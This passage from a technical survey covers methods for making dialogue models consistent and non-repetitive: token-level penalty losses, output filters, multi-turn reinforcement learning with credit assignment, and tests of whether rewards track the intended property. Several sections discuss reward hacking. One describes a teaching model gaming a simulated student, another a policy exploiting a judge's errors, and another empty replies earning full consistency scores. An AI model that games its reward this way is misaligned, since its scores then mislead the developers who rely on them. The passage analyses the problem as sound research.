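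Adolphs, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *The CRINGE Loss*, specify where the probability should go. For each word of a bad reply, their method samples an alternative from the model's own most probable words and trains the model to rank it higher. With $s^-$ as the model's score for the bad word and $s^+$ as its score for the alternative, the loss is

$$\log\bigl(1 + e^{\,s^- - s^+}\bigr).$$

The loss acts directly on only those two scores. But the replacement may be no better than the bad word, since the same model picks both.

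In *Antislop*, Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025) give the clearest evidence that word penalties can badly damage a model's writing if they push too hard. They trained a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model to avoid phrases that language models overuse in fiction. Their loss compares the first token of a banned phrase with several alternatives, and stops pushing once the alternatives lead by a set margin. Separate terms keep all the token scores near their original values. With these safeguards, training removed 85% of the banned phrases, and writing quality, as scored by GPT-5, stayed at 68 out of 100. Without the margin, training removed 98%, but quality fell to 20.

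Shea and Yu instead apply rewards to existing human text. They used Dialogue NLI labels to find about 42,000 human lines, and gave a reward of 1 to those that entail a persona fact and −1 to those that contradict one. The method takes little compute because the model generates nothing during training, and the lines it trains on are all fluent.

Shea and Yu's method, however, penalizes contradictions in almost the same way as the unlikelihood loss. It weights the penalty on each word by the model's current probability $p$ for that word, while the unlikelihood loss in effect weights it by $p/(1-p)$. For a word with a probability of 0.1, the weights are 0.10 and 0.11. The bigger difference is that Shea and Yu also reward entailment, while Li and colleagues treat neutral and entailing lines as equally good.

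One version, GOLD, also weights the entailing lines by probability, while the other, VaRMI, gives them full weight. Thirty users tested each model. GOLD raised the consistency rating from 3.67 to 4.30 out of 5 but lowered conversation quality from 3.20 to 2.77. Although its rewards were applied to fluent human lines, several users complained that it ignored what they had just said and talked about its persona. VaRMI raised consistency less, to 3.97, and quality rose slightly to 3.33.

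### Discarding flagged replies

An output filter doesn't require training the dialogue model, and a designer can change or remove it at any time. Usually the model writes several candidates, and the filter rejects those the detector flags or ranks them all by the detector's score. In *DIRECTOR*, Arora, Shuster and colleagues (2022) also tested PACER, which applies a classifier to the most likely next words as the model writes, then ranks the finished candidates.

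Adolphs and colleagues compared these methods with training losses, using the same human-labelled contradictions for all, and judged the results with a separate classifier. The times come from Arora and colleagues, who did not time the two losses.

| Method | Replies judged free of contradiction | Seconds per reply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 79.3% | 0.20 |
| Ranking finished candidates | 87.0% | 0.20 |
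| PACER | 91.5% | 7.56 |
| Unlikelihood loss | 92.3% | – |
| CRINGE loss, one round | 95.3% | – |

The losses did better than ranking and add no computation when the model is in use. But the dialogue model had only 400 million parameters, and the classifier used to judge the methods was trained on the same dataset as they were, so it may miss the same errors. The original model also scored 77.0% in Arora and colleagues' own test, which suggests that differences of two points mean little.

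Even perfect ranking fails when all the candidates are bad. Sato, Akama and colleagues (2022) tested how often this happens in *N-best Response-based Analysis of Contradiction-awareness in Neural Response Generation Models*, using questions that invite a contradiction. For example, a model that has said it is in North Carolina might be asked, "Aren't you in South Carolina?" With beam search, all ten of the best model's candidates were contradictory for 8% of these questions, compared with 23% for a 3-billion-parameter BlenderBot model.

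Unlikelihood training made individual candidates more consistent, but it also made them more alike. Sato and colleagues compared two versions of the BlenderBot model, one with ordinary further training and one with a strong unlikelihood term. On the same kind of question, the share of candidate lists with at least one consistent candidate, which is how often a perfect filter could send a consistent reply, fell from 99.6% to 93.7%. Within those lists, the share of consistent candidates rose from 75.9% to 96.8%, so a system that sent a candidate at random would be consistent 91% of the time instead of 76%. A loss that makes a model more consistent on its own can therefore make it less consistent when a good filter picks the reply.

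Filters can also change a fault without removing it. When Arora and colleagues blocked a GPT-2 model from repeating any 3-gram, it still tended to repeat itself in slightly different words.

Paech and colleagues tested output and training methods for removing banned phrases. When their sampler produces a complete banned phrase, it goes back to the phrase's first token, lowers that token's probability and generates again. At full strength it removed every banned phrase without lowering writing quality, but it cut generation speed by 69% to 96%, depending on the length of the list. A cruder filter, which bans the first token of each phrase everywhere, reduced the quality score from 68 to 28 with 8,000 phrases. They also used the sampler's corrections as training examples for a loss, which removed 83% of the same phrases with almost no drop in quality or speed.

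A softer sampler setting removed 90% of the phrases in ordinary writing but still allowed a phrase when a user explicitly asked for it.

### Ten candidates and a reward

Shi and colleagues combined a reward with an output filter in their donation system. The training works as follows:

1. The policy starts as a copy of ARDM, a GPT-2 dialogue model already trained on human donation conversations.
2. The program picks one human conversation. At each of the system's turns, the policy writes ten candidate replies.
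3. The detectors label each candidate repetitive, inconsistent or acceptable. A classifier marks the acceptable ones that use a persuasion strategy, such as an appeal to emotion.
4. Candidates earn 3, 2 or −2, as in the earlier four-reply example, and the human's actual reply earns 10. Sentences of more than 50 tokens incur a penalty of 3.
5. The conversation continues with the human's reply, whatever the policy wrote.
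6. After the last turn, the program normalises the rewards and updates the policy. It uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits the effect of each update, and a KL penalty for moving away from ARDM.

The program then takes another conversation, and stops early, after 35 conversations. Each pass covers only one conversation, so the policy had trained on about 70 turns and 770 replies, including the human ones, by the seventh pass, when it reached its best fit.

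The human reply scores far above the average because there is only one for every ten candidates. Suppose five candidates use a strategy, three are acceptable without one, and two are flagged. The average reward is then 27/11, or 2.45. If normalising subtracts this average, the human reply scores +7.55, the strategic candidates +0.55, the plain acceptable ones −0.45 and the flagged ones −4.45. Training would then slightly discourage plain acceptable replies, and the policy would learn partly by imitating people, whatever the detectors contributed.

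In step 5, the policy also learns from its own replies, but each reply follows a history that people wrote, so the policy never trains on conversations that already contain its own mistakes.

When the system talks to users, the policy again generates ten candidates. The same detectors discard the flagged ones, and a second classifier, the selector, screens the rest for persuasive replies. Its training data came from one expert, who spent three hours marking the acceptable candidates in ten conversations, which produced 1,077 labelled candidates.

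If none of the ten candidates passes the detectors, the model writes one more reply and sends it unchecked. This happened on 0.2% of turns. If each candidate had failed independently at the average rate of 15.6%, all ten would fail about once in a hundred million turns. Bad candidates must therefore cluster at difficult moments, when the filter is most needed.

### The trial with 50 users per system

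Each system talked to 50 crowdworkers, who could donate part of their $2 payment and then rated the conversation out of 5.

| System | Non-repetitiveness | Consistency | Overall experience | Average donation | Candidates passing the detectors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARDM alone | 3.17 | 3.95 | 3.61 | $0.33 | – |
| With filter | 3.25 | 3.84 | 3.75 | $0.38 | 83.9% |
| With filter and selector | 3.78 | 3.98 | 4.11 | $0.62 | 85.3% |
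| With filter, selector and reinforcement learning | 3.50 | 4.17 | 4.00 | $0.53 | 84.4% |

The last two rows isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. With it, consistency was higher and ratings of persuasiveness rose from 2.72 to 2.98, but non-repetitiveness, overall experience and donations were lower. The share of users who donated also fell, from 72% to 61%.

Shi and colleagues tested whether each system differed significantly from ARDM, but did not test the other systems against each other. They do not give the spread of the ratings, but individual ratings on a five-point scale typically vary by about one point, as they did in Shea and Yu's trial. At that spread, with 50 users per system, the difference between two averages has a margin of error of about 0.4, which is larger than both the gain of 0.19 in consistency and the loss of 0.28 in non-repetitiveness. Detecting a true difference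 of 0.19 reliably would take more than 400 users per system. The 11-point fall in the share of donors has a margin of error of about 18 points, so the trial does not show that reinforcement learning reduced donations.

The design would also hide much of any benefit. Both systems discarded flagged replies, so users rarely saw the faults the reward was meant to reduce. The trial did not include a version with reinforcement learning but no filter, which would have been a better test.

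The share of candidates that pass the detectors avoids this problem because it is measured before filtering. It is also the closest measure of what the reward was meant to improve. It was 85.3% without reinforcement learning and 84.4% with it. A difference this small could be chance, but it shows no sign of the expected improvement. The trial better supports using the filter and selector together at output. With both but no reinforcement learning, the system significantly beat ARDM on non-repetitiveness, overall experience and donations. The filter alone made little difference.

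### A classifier that worked at output and failed as a reward

Shi and colleagues' first reward used this same selector, a classifier, and worked poorly because the classifier favored common sentences. The system that used the classifier at output had the highest donations in the trial.

At output, the selector's mistakes have a limited effect. It can choose only from ten candidates the model has already written, so it can make a reply at most about ten times as likely, for example raising its probability from 0.1% to about 1%. Its choice doesn't change the model used for the next turn.

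A reward has no such limit, because its effects accumulate. Each update makes the favoured sentences more common among the candidates, so the classifier gives high scores to more of them in the next round and training reinforces them again. Enough updates could take the same sentence from 0.1% to near certainty. The classifier's average accuracy matters less than the direction of its errors, since the policy can keep moving towards whatever the classifier wrongly scores highly.

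Shi and colleagues rewarded passing the detectors instead because they had noticed that having more candidates pass led to more persuasive replies. The detectors were not obviously more accurate than the selector, but their errors may have been harder to exploit, or training may have ended before the policy learned to exploit them.

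## Rewarding a whole conversation

Shi and colleagues' policy replied to human-written conversation histories, and the reward scored each reply separately. Faults that take several turns to develop never appear in this setting. Abdulhai and colleagues point out that models playing depressed patients tend to be "cured" after a few turns with a therapist. Any one cheerful line could be in character, since depressed people have better moments, but a full recovery within one session is out of character.

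A reply can also cause a fault that shows up only later. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation* (Li, Monroe and colleagues, 2016) includes a conversation between two models about their age. One replies that it is 16, the other replies "16?", and the first replies "I don't know what you are talking about." The models then alternate between that sentence and "You don't know what you are saying." A repetition detector would penalise the later copies but not the line that started the loop, because it had not appeared before.

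### Which reply earned the score

To catch such faults, a designer can score the conversation as a whole. The designer then needs a way to estimate how much each reply contributed to the score, which researchers call the credit assignment problem.

Suppose a conversation's score is the share of its replies that are consistent. A ten-reply conversation with one contradiction, in reply 4, scores 0.9. If other conversations from the same opening average 0.7, training makes all ten replies more likely, including reply 4.

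Over many conversations this averages out, because a contradiction lowers the score of any conversation that contains it, but the signal is weak. If each of the other nine replies has a 20% chance of contradicting something, chance variation in those replies moves the score by about 0.12 (one standard deviation), while a contradiction in reply 4 lowers it by only 0.1. With 50 replies, the chance variation is 0.056 and the effect of the contradiction is 0.02, so training needs about five times as many conversations to detect the same fault.

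*Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026), which trains models to carry out tasks for users, describes the same problem. When the reward depends only on the final outcome, a useful question gets the same credit as a mistake or its later repair. *EIBench* (2026), which trains models to calm upset users, therefore adds a reward for each turn, based on how the reply changed a simulated user's mood.

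When each turn has its own reward $r_k$, the usual way to credit a reply at turn $t$ is the return, a sum of the rewards from that turn to the last turn $T$:

$$G_t = \sum_{k=t}^{T} \gamma^{\,k-t} r_k .$$

The discount $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward five turns later counts for 59% of its value. A reply gets no credit for earlier rewards, but it gets some credit for every later one, even if it did nothing to bring that reward about.

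### Two copies of one model

Li and colleagues created the design that later work follows. They trained a small network on about 80 million pairs of film subtitles, then had two copies of it talk to each other. Each copy saw only the previous two turns. Training began with two-turn conversations and worked up to five turns, with five candidate replies at each turn. They stopped at five turns because the number of possible conversations multiplies with every turn.

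Three rewards applied to each reply $a$. *Ease of answering* discourages replies that lead to a dead end:

$$r_1 = -\frac{1}{N_S}\sum_{s \in S}\frac{1}{N_s}\log p(s \mid a).$$

Here $S$ is a handwritten list of $N_S = 8$ dull answers, such as "I have no idea". $N_s$ is the length of answer $s$ in tokens, and $p$ is the model before reinforcement learning. The reward is high when a dull answer is unlikely to come next, so it can penalise the line that starts a loop.

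*Information flow* discourages speakers from repeating themselves. If $h_{p_i}$ and $h_{p_{i+1}}$ are vectors for two consecutive turns by the same speaker,

$$r_2 = -\log \cos(h_{p_i}, h_{p_{i+1}}).$$

*Semantic coherence* checks that the reply fits the conversation:

$$r_3 = \frac{1}{N_a}\log p(a \mid q_i, p_i) + \frac{1}{N_{q_i}}\log p_{\text{back}}(q_i \mid a).$$

The first term is the reply's average log-probability given the previous two turns, $p_i$ and $q_i$. The second uses a model trained in reverse to measure how well the reply predicts the partner's message. "I don't know" could answer almost anything, so it scores poorly on the second term. The total reward is $0.25\,r_1 + 0.25\,r_2 + 0.5\,r_3$.

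The information-flow reward has no upper limit. It rises from 0.69 at a cosine of 0.5 to 4.61 at a cosine of 0.01. After weighting, the difference is 0.98, enough to offset a drop of almost 2 in coherence. A speaker can therefore gain by changing the subject, and the trained model did sometimes start less relevant topics. Li and colleagues attribute this to a trade-off between relevance and avoiding repetition.

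The published update gives every reply in a conversation the same credit. It multiplies each reply's gradient by the conversation's total reward, including rewards earned before that reply.

Human judges compared the trained model with the version it started from, which had already learned to avoid dull replies.

| What judges compared | Trained model better | Starting model better | Tie |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
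| Quality of a single reply | 40% | 36% | 24% |
| How easy the reply is to answer | 52% | 23% | 25% |
| Quality of a five-turn conversation | 72% | 12% | 16% |

Judges saw little difference between the models' single replies but clearly preferred the trained model's conversations. This is good evidence that quality over several turns is a separate training goal.

The automatic results are less convincing. Simulated conversations lasted 4.48 turns on average, up from 3.40. But a conversation was counted as over when a speaker gave one of eight dull answers or largely repeated its own last turn, and the rewards penalised almost the same behaviour. The share of distinct word pairs across replies also rose, from 0.031 to 0.041.

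The trained model still got stuck in loops that the reward could not detect. In one, a speaker asks "How old are you?", the other answers "Twelve. What's your name?", and the first says "Daniel." The second speaker then asks "How old are you?" and the exchange starts again with the roles reversed. Each speaker cycles through three different lines, so no two consecutive turns match. Li and colleagues blame the short history that the model considers.

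### From words to utterances

Li and colleagues' update adjusts the probability of each word in a reply, even when the problem is that the model repeated a whole sentence, such as one about its dogs. Saleh, Jaques and colleagues (2019), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Open-Domain Dialog*, argue that working word by word makes credit assignment even harder, because a reward that depends on several turns has to be assigned to individual words from a vocabulary of 20,000.

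Their model writes a reply in two steps. A network that updates once per turn picks a vector $z_t$ to represent the whole utterance, and another network turns the vector into words $a_t$. The loss applies the reward to both choices:

$$L = -\bigl(\alpha R_t \ln p(z_t \mid s_t) + \beta R_t \ln \pi(a_t \mid z_t, s_t)\bigr),$$

where $s_t$ is the conversation so far, $R_t$ is the discounted future reward, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights. A penalty for repetition can now change what the model decides to say as well as how it words it.

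The model trained by talking to a fixed copy of itself, with each taking three turns after an opening line. Saleh and colleagues kept the conversations short because longer ones tended to deteriorate. One reward penalised words the model had used in its earlier turns, not only the last one, ignoring question words and very common words. Other rewards encouraged positive sentiment, questions and similarity to the partner's message, and penalised toxicity. The model could draw on only the last five utterances, because Saleh and colleagues discarded anything older.

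Applying rewards to utterances reduced repetition more than applying them to words alone, but made no difference for toxicity or sentiment, presumably because these depend mostly on word choice. People then chatted with the models and rated quality, fluency, diversity and relevance to what they had said, each from 1 to 7. The single-reward results come from one study and the rest from another.

| Reward | Level | Diversity | Total of four ratings |
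| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Repetition only | Words | 4.28 | 11.92 |
| Repetition only | Words and utterances | 4.41 | 13.12 |
| Questions only | Words | 2.45 | 9.80 |
| Questions only | Words and utterances | 4.47 | 14.14 |
| All five | Words | 3.67 | 13.84 |
| All five | Words and utterances | 4.26 | 14.49 |
| None | – | 4.43 | 14.27 |

The model trained with the word-level question reward scored low on diversity because it learned one question and kept asking it. It earned more reward than the utterance-level model, but users liked it least of all.

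With all five rewards, training at both the utterance and word levels beat training at the word level alone, but it scored only 0.22 points out of 28 higher than training without reinforcement learning. Diversity was slightly lower than without the rewards, even though one of them penalised repetition. The results support utterance-level credit over word-level credit more than they support the rewards.

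### Three measures of consistency

Abdulhai and colleagues used multi-turn training to make current language models more consistent. They trained simulated people instead of the assistants that talk to them, because developers use simulated people to train and test other systems. They cite earlier work in which a simulated student was easily talked into a learning style that was easier to teach, so the model being trained to teach could game its reward.

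Their three measures all use the judge $J(x, y)$ introduced earlier, which returns 1 for consistent and 0 for inconsistent. Suppose the speaker has a persona $P$ and says the lines $r_1, \dots, r_T$. *Prompt-to-line consistency* is the share of lines that agree with the persona:

$$C_{\text{prompt}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} J(P, r_t).$$

*Line-to-line consistency* compares each line with all the speaker's earlier ones and keeps the worst result:

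$$C_{\text{line}} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T}\min_{i<t} J(r_i, r_t).$$

*Q&A consistency* uses $K$ multiple-choice questions that the judge writes about the persona. After each turn $t$, the model answers every question, and the judge compares its answer $\hat a_{t,k}$ with the correct one, $a_k$:

$$C_{\text{QA}} = \frac{1}{TK}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{k=1}^{K} J(a_k, \hat a_{t,k}).$$

Thirty people rated the consistency of lines on a scale from 1 to 6, and the researchers counted ratings of 4 or more as consistent. The table shows how often the judge agreed with the raters.

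| Measure | Chat partner | Student | Patient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt-to-line | 75% | 90% | 88% |
| Line-to-line | 94% | 90% | 90% |
| Q&A | 50% | 72% | 78% |

The paper's text and tables give different averages. In the text, the judge agreed with people 77% of the time and people agreed with each other 69% of the time, while in the tables the figures are 80% and 73%. Both sets show the judge agreeing with people slightly more often than people agreed with each other. High agreement on line-to-line consistency is less impressive than it looks, because in most settings the judge rated nearly all lines consistent, and two raters who rarely object will usually agree.

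### Training patients, students and chat partners

Abdulhai and colleagues trained only on prompt-to-line consistency, which they considered the closest to human judgement and less compute-intensive than the others. They generated conversations with three models and trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to imitate those conversations. During PPO, which followed, the model played its role in full conversations with a fixed partner, and the judge scored each of its lines.

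The conversations have many turns, but each reward covers a single line. This avoids most of the credit problem while still making the model continue from its own mistakes. But the judge scores each line without the conversation around it. For Ethan, it flagged the two lines that introduced his search-and-rescue career but passed the next three, which continued the same story. A line about wilderness education fits an environmentalist from Wisconsin when read alone.

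The table gives the prompt-to-line scores. The last column is calculated from them.

| Role | Before training | After imitation | After PPO | Rise in score | Fall in inconsistency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chat partner | 0.619 | 0.980 | 0.981 | 58.5% | 95% |
| Student | 0.824 | 0.826 | 0.994 | 20.6% | 97% |
| Patient | 0.657 | 0.561 | 0.904 | 37.6% | 72% |

According to the abstract, the method reduces inconsistency by over 55%. That figure appears to come from the 58.5% rise in the chat partner's consistency score, which is a different quantity. The share of inconsistent lines fell by much more than 55% in all three roles.

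The headline figure is also little evidence about reinforcement learning, because imitation alone brought the chat partner to 0.980. PPO improved the other two roles. Imitation did not improve the student and made the patient worse, and an offline method that learned from lines labelled good or bad left both below where they started.

Llama 3.1 70B supplied the rewards and also scored the results. A policy that had learned to exploit the scoring model's mistakes would therefore look the same as one that had become more consistent.

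The published transcripts contain such mistakes. In the student task, the judge had to answer "yes" if a line contradicted the persona. For three of the five lines in one conversation, it wrote that the line matched the student's learning style but still answered "yes", so the conversation scored 0.4. If this was common, some of the student's improvement could come from phrasing that avoids this error.

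Human raters checked only ten lines per role from the trained models. Their ratings support the improvement, but the raters could easily have missed a habit that only the judge rated highly.

Two other tests were used to check for damage from training. On AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction following, the trained model scored 22.5% and the original 22.9%, so general ability seems intact. GPT-4o mini also rated ten conversations per role. The chat partner scored 96% for coherence and 84% for engagement, but the patient scored 50% on both and 35% for informativeness. There are no such ratings for the untrained model, so it's unclear whether training caused the patient's low scores.

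Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that consistency stays stable or improves as conversations get longer. That holds for the chat partner and the student, but the patient's score fell from 0.95 in 10-line conversations to 0.88 in 60-line ones. The untrained model's score fell further, from 0.74 to 0.57.

### False alarms add up over a conversation

The line-to-line formula takes the minimum over all earlier lines, so a single false alarm gives a line zero. If the judge wrongly flags a consistent pair 2% of the time and its errors are independent, a consistent line at turn $t$ loses its reward with probability

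$$1 - 0.98^{\,t-1}.$$

| Turn | Earlier lines | Chance of wrongly losing the reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 2% |
| 10 | 9 | 17% |
| 20 | 19 | 32% |
| 60 | 59 | 70% |

A speaker who never contradicted anything would score 0.82 on average over 20 lines and 0.58 over 60. In training, the penalty would fall mostly on late replies, regardless of their content.

In practice the errors are not independent, since a line that confuses the judge once will probably confuse it again, so they build up more slowly. Abdulhai and colleagues also don't run the formula as written. To save computation, they show the judge the whole conversation once per line and ask it to list any earlier lines in "CLEAR" conflict. The Llama model's score of 0.99 in open chat confirms that false alarms were far rarer than 2% per pair. With this method, the judge probably misses more contradictions, because it has to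 search the history and is told to ignore doubtful cases.

The minimum also penalizes the wrong line. Suppose a speaker gives a false home town in line 1 and the right one in each of the next 19 lines. All 19 conflict with line 1, so the score is 0. A speaker who gives the false town in all 20 lines scores 1. The mistake is in line 1, but that line is never penalized because the formula starts at line 2.

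### Full marks for saying nothing

A judge that checks only for contradictions doesn't penalize empty replies. "That's interesting, tell me more" contradicts no persona and no earlier line, so a speaker who only repeated it would score 1 on both prompt-to-line and line-to-line consistency. The Q&A measure wouldn't help much, because the model has access to its persona when it answers the questions.

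If a line with real content has a probability $p$ of being flagged, its expected reward is $1 - p$, while the empty line earns 1. Any risk of being flagged therefore makes the empty line the better choice. Under Mesgar and colleagues' reward, the line with content remains the better choice up to a risk of one third.

Abdulhai and colleagues also prompt the judge to check whether the intention behind a line fits the persona, so a strict judge could fail an empty line. The published verdicts suggest that this judge does not. It passed a line in which Deborah thanks Emilia for sharing her passion for nature, though almost any persona could say it.

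Consistency scores also don't penalise repetition itself. One sample conversation with a perfect score features Anaís, a social work student who likes to cook. All five of her lines are about food or flavours bringing people together, three mention bridging cultural gaps, and two open by thanking her partner for his interest in her story. The judge flagged the sentences Deborah copied from Emilia only because they placed Deborah in Duluth, and she could have repeated them without penalty if they had named no city.

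Scoring only failures is still attractive because, as *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) explains, people can agree more easily on what breaks a role-play than on what makes it good. Its benchmark therefore subtracts points for specific failures in long conversations, such as breaking character. For training, its developer, MiniMax, used feedback from real users, who can also react to dull replies.

### Recent ways to combine the two levels

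Li, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Profile-Driven User Simulation via Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Rewards for Task-Oriented Dialogues*, train a simulated customer who takes sales calls from a financial company. The reward for turn $t$ combines a score for the whole conversation with one for the reply:

$$r_t = 0.5\,r_{\text{profile}} + 0.5\,(0.30\,r_{\text{coherence}} + 0.15\,r_{\text{non-repetition}} + 0.25\,r_{\text{naturalness}} + 0.30\,r_{\text{business}}).$$

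For the profile score, a model writes a description of the customer based on everything the customer said, and a program measures how similar the description is to the assigned profile. A customer who says little of substance should score worse here than under a yes-or-no judge, because the model would have little to describe. The other scores measure whether the reply fits the context, doesn't repeat the previous one, sounds like speech and raises the assigned topic.

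The non-repetition score is 0 if the reply's cosine similarity to the customer's previous reply exceeds 0.8, and 1 otherwise. It has the same gap as the 2016 information-flow reward.

A repeat costs only 0.075 of the total reward, but the training method can make that matter a great deal. It samples eight conversations, averages the rewards within each, and compares every turn with the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of those eight averages:

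$$A_t = \frac{r_t - \mu}{\sigma}.$$

Averages vary less than single-turn values. For example, if $\sigma$ is 0.02, one repeat lowers that turn's signal by 3.75 standard deviations. But the profile score is the same for every turn, so half of the reward still can't show which reply was out of character.

Reinforcement learning raised the profile score from 0.843 to 0.926 and the naturalness score from 4.46 to 4.97 out of 5. Both tests reuse the scoring methods from training. General-purpose models with no special training already had profile scores of about 0.83 to 0.84, so even a loosely fitting description must score high. A more independent check is how well the model predicts what real customers said. Perplexity on this check hardly changed, from 17.52 to 17.49, which suggests that training made the simulated customer neither more nor less realistic.

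*MICA* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) addresses credit assignment more directly, in emotional support conversations. Methods like GRPO work best when they compare several replies to the same history, but conversations usually diverge after the first reply. Trying eight alternatives at every turn of a ten-turn conversation would require more than a billion conversations.

Their solution is to reward change. A judge tracks how far the user is from feeling supported, a distance $\phi_t$, and each reply earns

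$$r_t = \phi_{t-1} - \phi_t .$$

A good reply to a very upset user earns credit even if the user is still upset afterwards. Training combines this immediate reward with the return to capture effects that take several turns. It compares returns only with those at the same turn in other conversations, because returns vary systematically with the turn number.

On a test of long support conversations, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 68.9 before training, 73.6 after GRPO with one score per conversation, and 84.2 with this method. A simpler method that used the same turn rewards without the combination scored 78.3, so about half of the advantage over GRPO came from scoring each turn.

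A designer could use the same idea for consistency by letting $\phi_t$ be the number of unresolved contradictions. Ethan's false claim about where he grew up would then earn −1, later lines consistent with it would earn 0, and a correction would earn +1. The rewards for a mistake and its repair add up to zero, so the model would gain nothing by making mistakes in order to fix them. The judge would still have to recognise a repair, and an empty reply would still avoid a penalty.

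In *OSPD*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) question whether consistency needs a reward at all. Their model writes conversations from a 100-token summary of a character. A slowly updated copy of the model, given the full 2,000-token profile, then computes its own probabilities for every token, and training moves the first model's probabilities towards the copy's. Each token gets its own training signal, so there is no single score for the whole conversation to divide up.

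They compared this with their own version of Abdulhai and colleagues' training, testing all models with only the short summary.

| Training | Persona consistency at 10 turns | At 60 turns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Imitation | 82.0 | 60.0 |
| Multi-turn reinforcement learning | 86.0 | 74.0 |
| Matching the copy with the full profile | 88.2 | 83.0 |

The reward kept the model in character longer than imitation did, but the model still drifted. Abdulhai and colleagues reported better results, with near-constant scores for chat partners and students, but this test was harder because the models had to remember details of literary characters that were no longer in the prompt. The reinforcement-learning model lost 0.15 points on a five-point scale on characters it had not seen in training, compared with 0.08 for Xu and colleagues' method. Xu and colleagues ran each method once and built the competing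 version themselves, so the small differences between methods may not be reliable, but the nine-point gap at 60 turns is less likely to be due to chance.

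## Checking that a reward tracks the intended property

A reward that rises during training shows only that the policy has learned to score well. Designers need evidence from outside the reward to tell whether the policy also converses better. They can gather some of this evidence before training by testing the reward on labelled sentences, rated conversations and deliberately damaged replies. But the policy changes as it trains, so some faults in the reward appear only later.

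### Labelled pairs and rare contradictions

The usual first check is to run the detector on sentence pairs that people have labelled. This exposes detectors that don't work at all and shows which kinds of contradiction a better one misses. But as the example with GPT-5's error rates showed, the results are a poor guide to how many penalties will be deserved, because contradictions are much rarer in conversations than in test sets.

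Suppose a share $p$ of the policy's replies contain a contradiction. If the detector catches a share $r$ of these and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the others, the share of penalties that are deserved is

$$\frac{rp}{rp + f(1-p)}.$$

The table applies this to a detector that catches 90% of contradictions and has a false-alarm rate of 5%.

| Replies with a contradiction | Caught, per 10,000 replies | Wrongly flagged, per 10,000 replies | Penalties deserved |
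| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% (a balanced test set) | 4,500 | 250 | 95% |
| 2% | 180 | 490 | 27% |
| 0.5% | 45 | 498 | 8% |

The detector classifies 92.5% of the balanced test set correctly, but at a 2% contradiction rate, only about 27% of its penalties fall on actual contradictions. If training lowers that rate to 0.5%, the share falls to 8%, so the penalties become less accurate as the policy improves.

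Random false alarms need not ruin the training, because a contradictory reply is still 18 times as likely to be penalized as a consistent one. But if all the false alarms fell on replies that mention the persona, then at the 2% rate a policy would avoid 490 penalties per 10,000 replies by no longer writing such replies, and only about 170 by no longer contradicting itself, since some of the corrected replies would also trigger false alarms.

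A designer therefore needs to know which replies the detector wrongly flags, as well as how many. Labelling 100 flagged replies from the policy would estimate the 27% to within about nine points and show what the false alarms have in common. Missed contradictions are harder to find, because in this example there is only one in every 467 unflagged replies.

A good test result is also weak evidence that a classifier will judge the policy's own replies correctly. Mesgar and colleagues' classifier was right on 93.6% of the checked test pairs, but it labeled 83% to 87% of the policy's replies from before and after training as neutral, while human judges labeled 33% to 39% as neutral.

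Part of this gap comes from the difference in units described earlier. The definitions also differed: the judges counted a reply as consistent if it was relevant to some persona fact and contradicted nothing, whereas the classifier tested for entailment. The judges also counted contradictions of the conversation so far, which wasn't in the classifier's input. The comparison therefore can't show how often the classifier was wrong. People would have to label the same pairs under the same definitions to measure that.

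After training, the judges found 21% fewer contradictory replies, while the classifier found 4% fewer contradictory pairs. The judges read only 100 replies per system, so some of the 21% drop may be due to chance. But if the improvement was real, the classifier detected little of it.

### Ratings of whole conversations

A detector can label sentences correctly and still measure something that users don't notice. To check this, a designer can collect ratings of whole conversations and see whether the detector's score ranks them in the same order. The usual measure of agreement is Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match exactly and 0 when they are unrelated.

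Published correlations between predicted and human ratings are low. *Overview of Dialog System Evaluation Track* (Mendonça, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a competition to predict how students rated 120 conversations with six chatbots. The best correlation for non-repetition was 0.39, from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with a simple prompt. The two competing teams reached 0.11 and 0.22. The Llama model's correlation averaged 0.17 across ten qualities, which did not include consistency.

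The organisers allowed only judge models with fewer than 13 billion parameters, so larger ones might do better. The sample was also only 120 conversations, all rated by the same six students, and with that few conversations the true correlation for non-repetition could plausibly lie between 0.2 and 0.5.

Every automatic scorer in the competition favoured the Mistral chatbot, which the students ranked much lower. This is more worrying for training than the low correlations, because random errors would mostly cancel out over many conversations, but a shared preference for one chatbot's manner would reward a policy for imitating it.

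A good result on one type of conversation may not carry over to another. *ChatChecker* (2025) used GPT-4o to rate dialogues and found a correlation of 0.68 with human ratings of small talk. On three sets of task-oriented dialogues, the correlation was only 0.22 to 0.27. A designer building a donation or insurance system would need to check the reward against human ratings of donation or insurance conversations.

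Disagreement between raters also limits this check. Abdulhai and colleagues' raters agreed on whether a line was consistent 71% to 75% of the time, depending on the role, but some of that agreement was due to chance. Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance and ranges from 0 for chance agreement to 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.21 to 0.26. The paper's text gives an even lower average, 0.063. With agreement this low, researchers can use the ratings to identify a very bad judge but not to tell a good one from a slightly better one.

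### Editing a reply and watching the score

Ratings cover only the kinds of reply that existing chatbots write, but a policy in training will write other kinds. An edit test checks some of these in advance by changing one thing in a reply and comparing the scores before and after. Suppose a speaker has said "I love to cook for my two dogs". The table lists some edits to one of her later replies and how two scores should change, if higher is better for both.

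| Edit | Consistency score | Non-repetition score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Add "I've never owned a pet" | falls | unchanged |
| Add the earlier line word for word | unchanged | falls |
| Add the earlier line in different words | unchanged | falls |
| Reword the reply without changing its meaning | unchanged | unchanged |
| Add "My sister took the dogs last month" | unchanged | unchanged |
| Pad the reply by making its own point twice | unchanged | falls |

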